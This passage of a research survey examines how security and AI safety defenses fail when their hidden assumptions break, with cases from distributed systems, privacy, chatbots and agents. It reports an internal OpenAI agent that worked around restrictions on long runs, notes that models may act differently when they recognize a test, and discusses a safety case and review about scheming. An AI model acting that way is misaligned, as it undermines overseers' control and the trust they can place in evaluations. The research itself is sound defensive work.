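| Fixed script | 87.3% | 9.21 |
| Adapting to replies | 88% | 4.64 |

Adaptive patients reached a violation in about half as many turns, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how much pressure a safeguard has faced.

A high total also does not prove that the models became less safe over time. Suppose the chance of a violation is the same on every turn. To reach 87.3% within 20 turns, that chance p must satisfy

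1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.873

which gives p = 0.098, or about 10% per turn. The first violation would then come at about turn 7 on average, among the conversations that had one. With the fixed script it came later, at turn 9, so the risk per turn did increase. But the script was also becoming more demanding, and the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to length.

### Separating length from harder content

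To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to keep the important message fixed and change only the amount of harmless conversation before it. One experiment by Kalinich and colleagues came close. According to Peart and colleagues, Kalinich's team inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts, and found that models flagged the suicidal thoughts less reliably further into a conversation. This supports an effect of length itself, but therapy transcripts contain distress of their own, so a longer one also gives the model more sensitive material.

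Comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn scores are more widely quoted but harder to interpret. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores replies to people in crisis against criteria that clinicians wrote or revised. Across 25 models, the average score was 74.2% on single-turn tasks and 68.5% on multi-turn ones. But 416 of the 419 multi-turn tasks have exactly three user messages, so the comparison covers very short conversations. The two sets of tasks also differ in content. The researchers say the multi-turn tasks may be harder or have more demanding criteria, but they don't determine what caused the lower score.

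They had also tried to measure whether replies got worse from turn to turn, but withdrew that analysis because the clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed hardly more than they would by chance. Like Peart and colleagues, they scored only the final reply. To check what they missed by doing so, they reviewed a sample of conversations in which a model had recognized the crisis but omitted a required step for getting help. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, an earlier reply had offered a route to help that the final reply left out.

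DistressBench comes with 20 longer conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen contain at least one violation, most often flattery or excessive agreement. These conversations are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers were trying to provoke failures and used only one model.

Other models do well in conversations of moderate length. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 combinations of models and settings with 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The best combination scored 96.1 out of 100 on recognizing and exploring risk. Overall scores were almost as high for patients in imminent danger, averaging 96.4, as for low-severity patients, averaging 96.8. Models were weakest at asking questions to find out how serious a risk was, where scores averaged 79.9 and the lowest was 22.1.

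GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in K-Bench, 98.96, but in Peart and colleagues' test it met the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations with spread-out signs. Both tests used about 20 messages, but they differed in scoring and in the reason for the conversation. K-Bench simulates people seeking mental health support, while Peart and colleagues' user wants help with dinner and mentions sleeping badly. A developer who relied on K-Bench to declare 20-message conversations safe would miss the failures in Peart and colleagues' test. An operating envelope for a chatbot should therefore include how users reveal a problem and whether they resist help, as well as the number of messages.

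### OpenAI's repairs

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI described updating ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It estimated that responses falling short of its rules had become 65% to 80% less common across several areas of mental health. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version complied with the rules 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

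OpenAI also built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on this test and stayed safe more consistently than earlier models as conversations grew longer. OpenAI chose the cases and wrote the rules, so these figures show improvement by its own standards. The experts who judged responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

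Seven months later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addressed danger that becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. A separate model carries this information from one conversation to another by writing *safety summaries*, short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns.

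| Type of risk | Improvement in safe responses, one long conversation | Improvement in safe responses, several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI reported these improvements without the starting rates. But a rate cannot rise above 100%, so an improvement of 50% means that ChatGPT had previously given the safe response in at most two thirds of the long self-harm conversations:

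100% / 1.5 = 67%

If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either figure is far below the 95% it had estimated the previous October. The two tests used different conversations, and the later test focused on cases where earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. A model that is reliable in one kind of long conversation can apparently be unreliable in another.

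Safety summaries also depend on the system detecting something worth noting in the first conversation, and so far they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them.

Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June and July 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. The summaries are part of ChatGPT, so the model's low scores don't show that these repairs failed. But the results suggest that a developer who builds a chatbot on the same model should not assume it comes with ChatGPT's protection.

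### Long autonomous runs

Tests that are too short can also miss problems in agents that work alone for hours or days. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model it had trained for long tasks and was using internally, with limited access and under monitoring. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by working around restrictions.

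Many of the existing controls checked one action at a time. This works badly on a long run because each step can look acceptable even if the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. A chatbot that judges each message separately has a similar problem with Peart and colleagues' five warning signs.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new tests.
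- It trained the model to remember its instructions on long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access under continued monitoring. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt harmless work less often.

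Replaying old failures is a good way to check a repair, but it gives less evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Longer tests would help, although a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that developers should also release such models gradually and be ready to pause them. It had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. Some runs can last for weeks, so that period may have included few of the longest ones.

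## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

In each case, a defense had been proven or had passed its tests, but the proof or tests took a condition for granted. The table lists one main example from each.

| Case | Guarantee | Assumption | How it fails | Loss | Repair | What the repair assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocols | Honest machines never disagree, even if three of seven are malicious | Messages arrive by a deadline | Evidence of double voting comes too late | One malicious machine is enough to cause disagreement | A protocol that stays safe when messages are late | At most two of seven machines are faulty |
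| Detectors of compromised agents | The detector finds compromised agents | Agents act in rounds | Out-of-date messages make healthy agents look suspicious | G-Safeguard's F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.43 | Monitor each agent's activations | Access to activations, and normal runs from a similar task |
| Checks before an agent acts | The agent buys only within the user's limit | Nothing changes between check and action | The page changes while the model is deciding | All ten agents fail when data changes | Check again just before acting | The monitor can detect the change |
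| Constant-time cryptography | Running time reveals nothing about the key | Instructions take the same time for all data | The processor's speed depends on the data | A full key in 36 hours | Reject the attacker's messages earlier | No other message causes a similar leak |
| Differential privacy | One person's record changes the odds only slightly | The software draws each batch independently | Shuffled batches reveal where a record is | Claimed ε of 3.00, measured ε of 12.73 | Independent draws | The rest of the program also matches the proof |
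| Open-weight models | Removed knowledge stays gone | The weights keep their precision | Rounding erases small changes | Retained knowledge rises from 21% to 83% | Filter the training data | The developer knows what to exclude |
| Chatbots | The chatbot responds to signs of danger | The signs appear together | The chatbot misses signs spread over many messages | GPT-5.5 meets the standard in 3% of conversations instead of 59% | Train it to use earlier signs | It can recognize those signs |

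The first loss is a calculation and the others are measurements. They can't be ranked because they use different units, and even figures in the same unit may not be comparable. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations they examined calculated an attack success rate, but that these studies counted different events. An attack may "succeed" against one message, one agent or a whole run, so 60% in one study may mean something different from 60% in another.

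### Where the assumptions came from

For consensus and cryptography, the assumption was part of the theory. The proof for a synchronous protocol includes a deadline, and the usual proof for a cipher leaves out running time. For differential privacy, the assumption failed in the code, because programmers shuffled data that the proof assumes is drawn independently.

Tests supported the main defenses in the four AI cases, and the defenses' assumptions came from the design or the test setup. Wang and colleagues, for instance, designed G-Safeguard to work in rounds.

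Default settings can also introduce assumptions, as with OpenAI's parallel guardrails. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes another example in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building multi-agent systems. By default, agents that run in parallel share data without coordination. In a test that used simple programs in place of language models, one program edited a text while another summarized it. LangGraph saved a summary of the old version and gave no warning.

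A proof that a computer has checked step by step can still depend on false assumptions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
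|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | A duplicated packet lets an old update overwrite a newer one |
| Disk code | 3 | A crash while saving loses data |
| Resource limits | 3 | Helping a server that is far behind crashes the leader |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires the system to execute each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashes, a tool reports that any program is correct |

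The first three rows concern the "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the network and operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs depended on an execution condition, such as a lost packet, a crash or a server that had fallen behind. In Chapar, for example, the algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. The other two bugs depended on what a client sent.

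The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the consensus and replication protocols. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four unverified systems in one year. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems were larger and in wide use, but it suggests that the proofs worked for the parts they covered. The specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit that tests these parts, for example by duplicating packets and interrupting disk writes, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

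### Whether anyone had stated them

Many of these assumptions were documented, but often where users were unlikely to look. The paper that introduced DP-SGD disclosed its shuffling, and OpenAI's guide explains when parallel guardrails can act too late. Tamirisa and colleagues called their method the first to be robust under "the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", which limits the claim to the attacks they tested. A developer who remembers only that the safeguard is "tamper-resistant" would miss that limit.

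IronFleet's developers told Fonseca and colleagues that they already knew their specification allowed the system to execute a request twice. IronFleet had code to prevent this, but the program still passed verification after the researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines. The developers responded by adding a comment to the source code, which doesn't help someone who knows only that IronFleet is "verified".

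Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, looked at how often researchers state such conditions for cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars, in which computers control physical equipment. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, then labeled each with one or more types. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Among the assumptions, 53.8% of labels concerned the mathematical model and 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, meaning how the system measures and interprets its surroundings. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind claims about performance or feasibility.

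This gap is surprising because a proof that a car will brake for every pedestrian it detects offers little protection if the camera misses one. One paper in the survey shows how to state such a condition. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

The survey measures what researchers write, so page limits may explain some of the gap. Li and colleagues also warn that they may have counted some assumptions about perception under their broad label for the mathematical model. They left out research on security and real-time scheduling, so the survey provides little evidence of how often researchers state the timing assumptions behind security defenses.

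### Failures with and without an attacker

Several of the defenses can fail in ordinary use, without an attacker. A ticket price can rise by itself, a company may quantize a model to save memory, and a distressed person may mention symptoms over many messages. A detector can also wrongly isolate healthy agents and disrupt their work.

The timing attacks and the privacy attacks require someone who sets out to exploit the leak. Consensus failures only sometimes require an attacker. In the seven-machine example, late messages can't cause disagreement unless at least one machine is malicious, but a database that relies on leases can return outdated data just because a clock is slow.

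How visible failures are affects how much an operator can learn from experience. Customers complain when an agent buys the wrong ticket, so a company can count these failures and estimate their rate. If an attacker recovers a key by timing a server, the server keeps working normally and the operator may not notice. Years without a reported incident are therefore much weaker evidence that constant-time code is secure than that a shopping agent is reliable.

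### Whether protection falls sharply

Saying that defenses "degrade sharply" when an assumption fails can mean that the loss is large or that it is sudden. Most of the cases include a large loss. Showing that a loss is sudden requires measuring protection at several points as the condition changes, but the main tests of detectors and Peart and colleagues' test of chatbots each compared only two conditions. The detector tests compared rounds with task queues, and the chatbot test compared warning signs that came together with signs that were spread out.

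Consensus fits the claim best. The seven-machine protocol can remain safe with up to three malicious or late machines in total, but can fail completely with four. A single purchase by an agent is similar, because the price is either within the limit or above it.

The speed of a consensus protocol is less predictable. PBFT lost 92% of its throughput when its leader delayed messages by one millisecond. *Cassandra* (2026) introduces a consensus protocol of the same name and tests it alongside others, including HotStuff, with faulty machines that delay messages by 50 milliseconds. Measuring only throughput would have missed most of the slowdown, because throughput barely fell in any of the protocols, while latency, the time each request takes, rose by 40% in Cassandra and nearly 300% in HotStuff.

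Quantization looks sudden, since unlearning survived at 8 bits and often failed at 4. But Zhang and colleagues did not report results in between. For the earlier example, in which the largest weight is 200 and unlearning changes one weight by 3, the same calculation at other precisions gives:

| Bits | Rounding step | Chance that the change survives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.56 | 100% |
| 7 | 3.13 | 96% |
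| 6 | 6.25 | 48% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 24% |
| 4 | 25 | 12% |

The loss may be a fairly steady decline that looks sudden because nobody measured the points in between. Real unlearning changes different weights by different amounts, which would probably smooth the decline further.

The chatbot and differential privacy cases fit the claim poorly. Spreading out the warning signs reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate only from 97% to 87%, although GPT-5.5's fell to nearly zero. The formal privacy guarantee fails as soon as ε exceeds the claimed value, but the size of the excess varies. In about a third of the settings that Annamalai and colleagues tested, the measured ε did not substantially exceed the claimed ε.

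Timing attacks are gradual in another way, because the attacker recovers the key bit by bit. The loss is total once the attacker has the whole key, but limiting the number of requests can stop the attack before then.

A condition can also worsen gradually and then cause a sudden failure, as the Patriot's clock error did. Verdi had several limits of this kind, and each of the first two fixes left a higher limit in place. At first, a server that was offline while the others processed about 200 requests could crash when it tried to catch up. After a fix for that, a gap of about 2,500 requests made the leader stop answering clients. With both problems fixed, a gap of more than 500,000 crashed the leader.

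### What the repairs cost

Some repairs slow a system only slightly. Cloudflare's early check made part of SIKE 5% slower, and rechecking a web page added less than 0.05 seconds to each agent step. Xu and colleagues report that detection with AcMAS takes 0.22% as long as the language model's own work. When AcMAS finds a problem, correcting the agent's reply adds another 12.4%.

The larger drawback is often reduced usefulness. Rechecking the page can cancel purchases after harmless changes, and AcMAS cannot protect agents that run on a commercial model through its provider's interface. A developer who shuffles data and wants the actual ε to be 1.96 may need four and a half times as much noise.

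For consensus, the main drawback of giving up the deadline is a lower fault limit, which can matter more than speed. *Dynamically Sharded Ledgers on a Distributed Hash Table* (2024) chooses a synchronous protocol partly for this reason. Its system uses *sharding*, which divides machines into groups that each handle part of the work. If 20% of all machines are malicious and a group has 30 machines chosen at random, a synchronous protocol fails when at least 15 of them are malicious, which happens in about 0.02% of groups. A partially synchronous protocol can fail with 10 or more, which happens in about 6% of groups. For this system, relying on the deadline may be safer than giving it up, if the network is reliable enough.

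The partially synchronous protocol also depends on a timing assumption for liveness. According to *Falcon* (2025), the timers in such protocols are hard to tune, and some network attacks can stop the protocols from making any progress.

### When the laboratory condition is unlikely

Researchers can also make a defense look worse than it is by testing it under conditions that rarely occur. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this happened in research on *federated learning*, which trains one model on data from many devices. In each round, a server sends the model to some of the devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. An attacker who controls some devices can make the model less accurate by sending harmful updates.

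Earlier studies usually assumed that between 20% and 50% of the devices were compromised. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who takes over the software on each device. They allow 0.1% for one who can only change its data. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying enough devices would cost

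25% of a billion phones: 250,000,000 × $25 = $6.25 billion
0.01% of a billion phones: 100,000 × $25 = $2.5 million

They tested attacks on three datasets at the lower percentages. Their simplest defense, *norm-bounding*, shrinks any update that exceeds a maximum size, much as DP-SGD clips gradients. With this defense, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. More complicated defenses offered no clear advantage, and some would be too slow for a large system.

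They also conclude that federated learning is robust with no defense, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the paper's introduction, an attacker with 0.01% of the devices lowers accuracy on a handwriting task by ten percentage points, but in the main results the drop is about two. The researchers also scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that was ruined later could still score well.

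The number of devices per round matters too. The experiments used 25 to 50, but the paper says that real systems can use up to 5,000. If 0.01% of devices are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one is

50 devices: 1 − 0.9999^50 = 0.5%
5,000 devices: 1 − 0.9999^5,000 = 39%

With plain averaging, one enormous update can ruin the model, so the undefended system may be much less safe in production than in these tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack. The norm-bounding result is more convincing because the server limits the size of every update.

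The study is also limited to attacks that reduce accuracy in general, and does not cover those that plant a specific hidden behavior. It assumes the company can stop attackers from creating millions of fake accounts. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of real systems but also an interest in the conclusion.

A failure in a laboratory shows that a defense can break under a certain condition. How much that matters depends on the guarantee. If it covers every case, as differential privacy's does, a single counterexample disproves it, however unlikely the circumstances. To estimate the risk to users, researchers also need to know how often the condition occurs, or what resources an attacker would need to create it.

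The seven cases differ in how much of this evidence they have. For consensus, researchers measured message delays between real data centers for three months. The tests of shopping agents did not measure how often pages change at a bad moment, nor did the tests of chatbots measure how often users scatter warning signs. With open-weight models, an attacker can try any training setting on their own computer, so a setting that defeats the safeguard is a realistic threat even if it is rarely used.

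The percentages from federated learning do not apply to small groups of agents. Xu and colleagues compromised up to 40% of the agents in their main experiments and 75% in a further test. These shares are far higher than 0.01%, but one compromised agent in a system of eight is already 12.5%. Agents may also share a model or sources, as Yang and colleagues point out, so one misleading document could affect several at once.

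Calling a condition unlikely is also an assumption about deployment, and it needs evidence, as the Army's misjudgment of Patriot running times showed.

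## Existing methods for finding hidden assumptions

Engineers, planners and safety reviewers can look for hidden assumptions before deployment in different ways. Some run a system under bad conditions and watch what fails. Others check documents for the unstated assumptions behind a plan or safety argument.

### Jepsen tests

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing delays, losses or other disturbances to see how a system responds. Jepsen, the database-testing project, injects faults into real database software on real machines:

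1. A control machine installs the database on several servers.
2. Client programs send it randomly generated operations, such as reads and writes. The test software records when each one starts and ends and what it returns. This record is called the history.
3. Meanwhile, a program called the "nemesis" causes faults, for example by cutting network links, killing processes or changing clocks.
4. A checker compares the history with a consistency rule.

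Suppose a read must return the latest confirmed value. One client changes a balance from 80 to 50 and receives confirmation. If another client then reads the balance and gets 80, the checker reports a violation. It can do this without information about the database's inner workings.

Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) reports that this database can lose transactions it has already confirmed. Galera copies data to several servers, and under the recommended settings it confirms a transaction before saving it to disk. If one server crashes, the others still have the data. If they all crash in quick succession, the transaction may be lost. MariaDB's documentation had called the setting "a safer, recommended option", according to the MariaDB bug report *Galera*. That advice assumed that the servers would not crash at nearly the same time, but a shared power supply or bug could cause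 them to.

Jepsen also found that Galera sometimes lost updates when there were no faults. Testers therefore need fault-free runs for comparison, or they may blame a fault for an error that also occurs without it.

Some vendors openly state the trade-off between speed and durability. Synadia, the company behind the messaging system NATS, explains that its servers save outstanding writes to disk every two minutes by default, and that operators can change the interval.

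A Jepsen test can also establish part of an operating envelope. Kingsbury (2019), in *YugaByte DB 1.1.9*, reported that after repairs the database passed several consistency tests "as long as clocks are well-synchronized". But a test can only reveal a fault if its setup allows that fault to occur. Many developers run their test servers in containers that share one machine. According to Jepsen's documentation, containers have no real clocks of their own, so tests that use them generally can't reveal errors caused by disagreeing clocks.

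Jepsen acknowledges that its tests can find errors but cannot prove that a system has none. The tests are also hard to repeat exactly because timing on a real network varies between runs.

### Simulation and chaos engineering

*Deterministic simulation* lets developers replay any failure as often as they need to. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes how the company runs the real code of its financial database on one machine, with a simulated network, disks and clock. Simulated time passes quickly, so a few minutes can cover events that would take months in real use.

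The simulator can also check the state of every server, whereas an outside test can usually check only the answers. A database may keep answering because a majority of its servers work, even though the rest are stuck.

However, Jepsen found a bug that this simulator had missed. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why. To find payments that match two conditions, the database reads two lists in time order. When it is further along in one list, it skips ahead in the other, and the bug could make it stop too early. The test contained a hidden assumption, because the developers had simplified its data so that each payment matched exactly one of the prepared searches. As a result, the two lists always lined up and the database never had to skip. When the developers switched to random payments and searches, the simulator reproduced the bug easily.

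Chaos engineering goes further than either method and injects faults into the system that customers are using. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe how Netflix does this. In their hypothetical example, engineers want to know whether people can still watch videos if the service that remembers where they stopped watching fails:

1. The engineers choose a measure of normal operation, here the number of videos that users start per second.
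2. They predict that the fault will not change it much.
3. They make the service fail for a small group of users and leave a control group alone.
4. They compare the two groups.

Netflix's first tool of this kind, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. Basiri and colleagues report that all of the company's engineers now design their services to survive these shutdowns. Netflix also automates the experiments and keeps repeating them, because it changes its software and settings hundreds of times a day, which makes old results less trustworthy.

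*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the method, recommends experimenting with real traffic because systems behave differently depending on their surroundings. This may be the hardest part of chaos engineering to adopt. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the method, found surprisingly few sources that discussed experiments on live systems.

Chaos engineering is better suited to testing reliability than to testing some safety guarantees. A timing attack would not change the number of videos started per second, and a developer could hardly justify switching off a chatbot's crisis safeguards for a random group of users.

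### Faults in messages between agents

Researchers have begun to inject faults into AI agents too, for instance by changing web pages on a schedule while an agent works. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturbed the messages that agents send one another. They conducted more than 29,000 runs with three language models on 100 tasks, which included online shopping, website administration and software repair. They compared three topologies:

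- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose results go to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor gives the worker a task, checks the results and makes the decision.
- **Flat:** the same chain as the sequential system, plus a direct link that carries the worker's results to the deciding agent.

In the main experiment, the researchers either dropped the request to the worker or interfered with the worker's results by dropping them, delaying them past a deadline, removing part of them, altering them or replacing them with an old message.

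Their software confirmed that each fault reached its target by comparing the original message with the one that arrived, or by checking the delivery log. They excluded runs that ended before the chosen message was due, which removed 318 of the 16,200 planned faults. In runs without faults, messages passed through the same software unchanged, so the software itself cannot explain the difference.

This check matters because many network faults never reach the agents. In a separate experiment of 3,600 runs, the researchers disturbed lower layers of the system, for example by dropping network packets. In 36.0% of the runs, they recorded no effect on the messages the agents received. If a system failed every time a fault got through, a tester who skipped the check would still record a 36% success rate and might conclude that the system was fairly robust.

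Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Under faults, the flat system completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential system 3.3% and the hierarchical system 3.2%.

The main experiment favored the flat system because five of its six faults affected the worker's results on their way to the next agent, while the direct link carried a copy made before the fault. When a fault struck earlier, the flat system's success rate differed from the others' by less than one percentage point. The spare route helped only when the fault missed it. In a further test with 18 runs per condition, the flat system completed all of them when the fault affected one route and none when it affected both.

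A lost message also did less harm if an agent could get the information again. In the website administration tasks, workers read tables repeatedly. In 82 of the 110 examined runs of the sequential and hierarchical systems where a table went missing, another table arrived later, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which no other table arrived all failed.

Many failures gave no immediate warning. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% continued without an error or rejection when the fault occurred. The share depended heavily on the fault:

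| Fault | Failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the worker's results is missing | 76.2% |
| The worker's results are altered | 26.3% |
| An old message replaces the results | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| The results never arrive or miss the deadline | 0% |

A missing message tends to stop the work, but an incomplete one can look normal. The flat system's spare route mainly prevented failures that were easy to notice. It failed silently in 16.6% of runs, close to the sequential system's 17.6%. Because the flat system failed less often overall, silent failures made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% for the sequential system.

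The first row of the table partly reflects strict scoring. Some tasks required the right supporting evidence as well as the right answer. In one example, the answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing.

Zhou and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, but not whether a defense still worked. If the message approving a payment gets lost, a safe system stops and fails the task, while an unsafe one may pay anyway and complete it. Task success can also hide a failed check. In one set of their tests, the flat system completed every task, even though an agent accepted faulty evidence in 97.2% of the runs.

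Zhou and colleagues describe two other tools. ReliabilityBench tests tool-using agents when outside services or actions fail, and MAS-FIRE covers a broader set of failures, including message faults. *Position*, a set of conference slides on multi-agent systems, recommends that benchmarks also vary how often agents compete for the same data. In its example, one agent writes code that calls a function while another renames that function. Each change is correct by itself, but together they crash the program. A benchmark that runs one agent at a time would never produce this error.

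### Dewar's planning method

Fault injection only tests conditions that someone has thought to vary. Dewar's method, assumption-based planning, can help planners find more of them. It has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in a plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that the plan depends on them and events could plausibly overturn them.
3. Choose *signposts*, warning signs that an assumption is beginning to fail.
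4. Take *shaping actions* to keep the assumption true.
5. Prepare *hedging actions* in case it fails anyway.

Here is how the Army might have applied the method to the Patriot battery at Dhahran:

| Part of the method | Patriot example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A battery runs for only a few hours between restarts |
| Load-bearing? | Yes, because the battery loses a Scud after about 20 hours |
| Vulnerable? | Yes, because batteries in the Gulf generally stayed in one place |
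| Signpost | A battery has been running for 8 hours |
| Shaping action | Order crews to restart every 8 hours |
| Hedging action | Cover the same area with a second battery that restarts at a different time |

A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Dewar links signposts with warning times in part of the book. An alarm after 20 hours would have come too late, but one after 8 hours would have left the crew about 12 hours for a restart that took at most 90 seconds.

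The method produces a list of assumptions and actions, not a measurement. RAND has used it for Army planning, and *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, applied it to counterterrorism. These uses show that the method works for quite different kinds of plans, but they don't show how many assumptions it misses.

Assumption-based planning (ABP) will miss any assumption that nobody in the room thinks of. A planner could easily have asked how long a Patriot missile battery would run, but probably would not have asked whether every part of its software converted time in the same way. Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, describes a "relatively narrow niche" for the method, testing and improving existing plans. It is therefore still useful for a defense that has been designed but not yet deployed.

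### Safety cases and counter-cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so reviewers can see what the conclusion depends on.

Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm through *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that this would require both a high level of stealth and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what the model is and how people are using it. It concluded from its tests that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

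Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument. Six reviewers each worked on it for about one day a week over three months:

1. They read the safety case separately and wrote down their concerns.
2. They tried to establish what the main claim covered and which decision it supported.
3. They described the system and made their own list of ways it could cause harm.
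4. They checked the evidence and looked for counterexamples.
5. They wrote *counter-cases*, arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will happen. It only has to show that a claim the conclusion needs lacks support.

One such claim was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the reviewers defined as losses above $1 billion or a large number of casualties. As a counterexample, they pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own threshold.

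Their first counter-case concerns the tests. Google DeepMind had not clearly stated whether its claim covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. This matters because the tests of situational awareness mostly took place in single sessions, while a deployed model with memory could learn about its situation over many sessions. The tests also varied little, since nine of the eleven measured essentially the same ability.

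The reviewers recommend either testing the whole system as deployed or limiting the claim to what the developer tested. In their other two counter-cases, they argue that the safety case never describes human oversight in practical terms, and that testing a product cannot replace checks on how the company develops and manages it.

They found similar gaps in how the safety case defined where and for how long its claim applied. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The safety case also had no clear expiry point, even though it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers were trying to improve.

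More tests of the same kind would not have been enough. The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. If tests are independent, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about

ln(20) / 10^−9 = 3 billion

tests without a single failure, all under conditions that match deployment.

The review also has limits. The reviewers judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. They had little contact with the company, so some of the information they found missing may exist but be unpublished. They also analyzed the argument without running new tests on the model. A review like this can show that memory or tools might matter, but measuring how much they matter requires tests.

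Google DeepMind's argument was at least explicit enough for outsiders to challenge. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that the documents 12 AI companies had published about managing catastrophic risks were less explicit. They scored each document on 65 criteria, one of which was whether the company stated the assumptions behind its assurance processes. These are its ways of showing that a model is safe when security and safeguards against misuse may not be enough.

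Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on that criterion. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it acknowledged that such processes depend on assumptions, such as assumptions about how a model tends to behave. But it did not list the assumptions for each process. Ten companies also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in outside risks. Such changes, for example attackers becoming more capable, could serve as signposts. The scores cover only published commitments, so some companies may keep fuller lists that outside reviewers cannot check.

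## A design for evaluation suites that test assumptions early

Before a developer releases a defense, an evaluation suite could test it by combining fault injection with a systematic search for assumptions. The seven steps below are a proposal for such a suite. Each adapts an existing method, but nobody has tested the combination.

| Step | Adapted from |
|---|---|
| 1. State the guarantee and its conditions in a fixed form | Yang and colleagues' defense contracts, and safety cases |
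| 2. List differences between the test and deployment | The first step of Dewar's assumption-based planning |
| 3. Vary one condition at a time | Jepsen's fault injection, with fault-free runs for comparison |
| 4. Test pairs of conditions | Combinatorial software testing |
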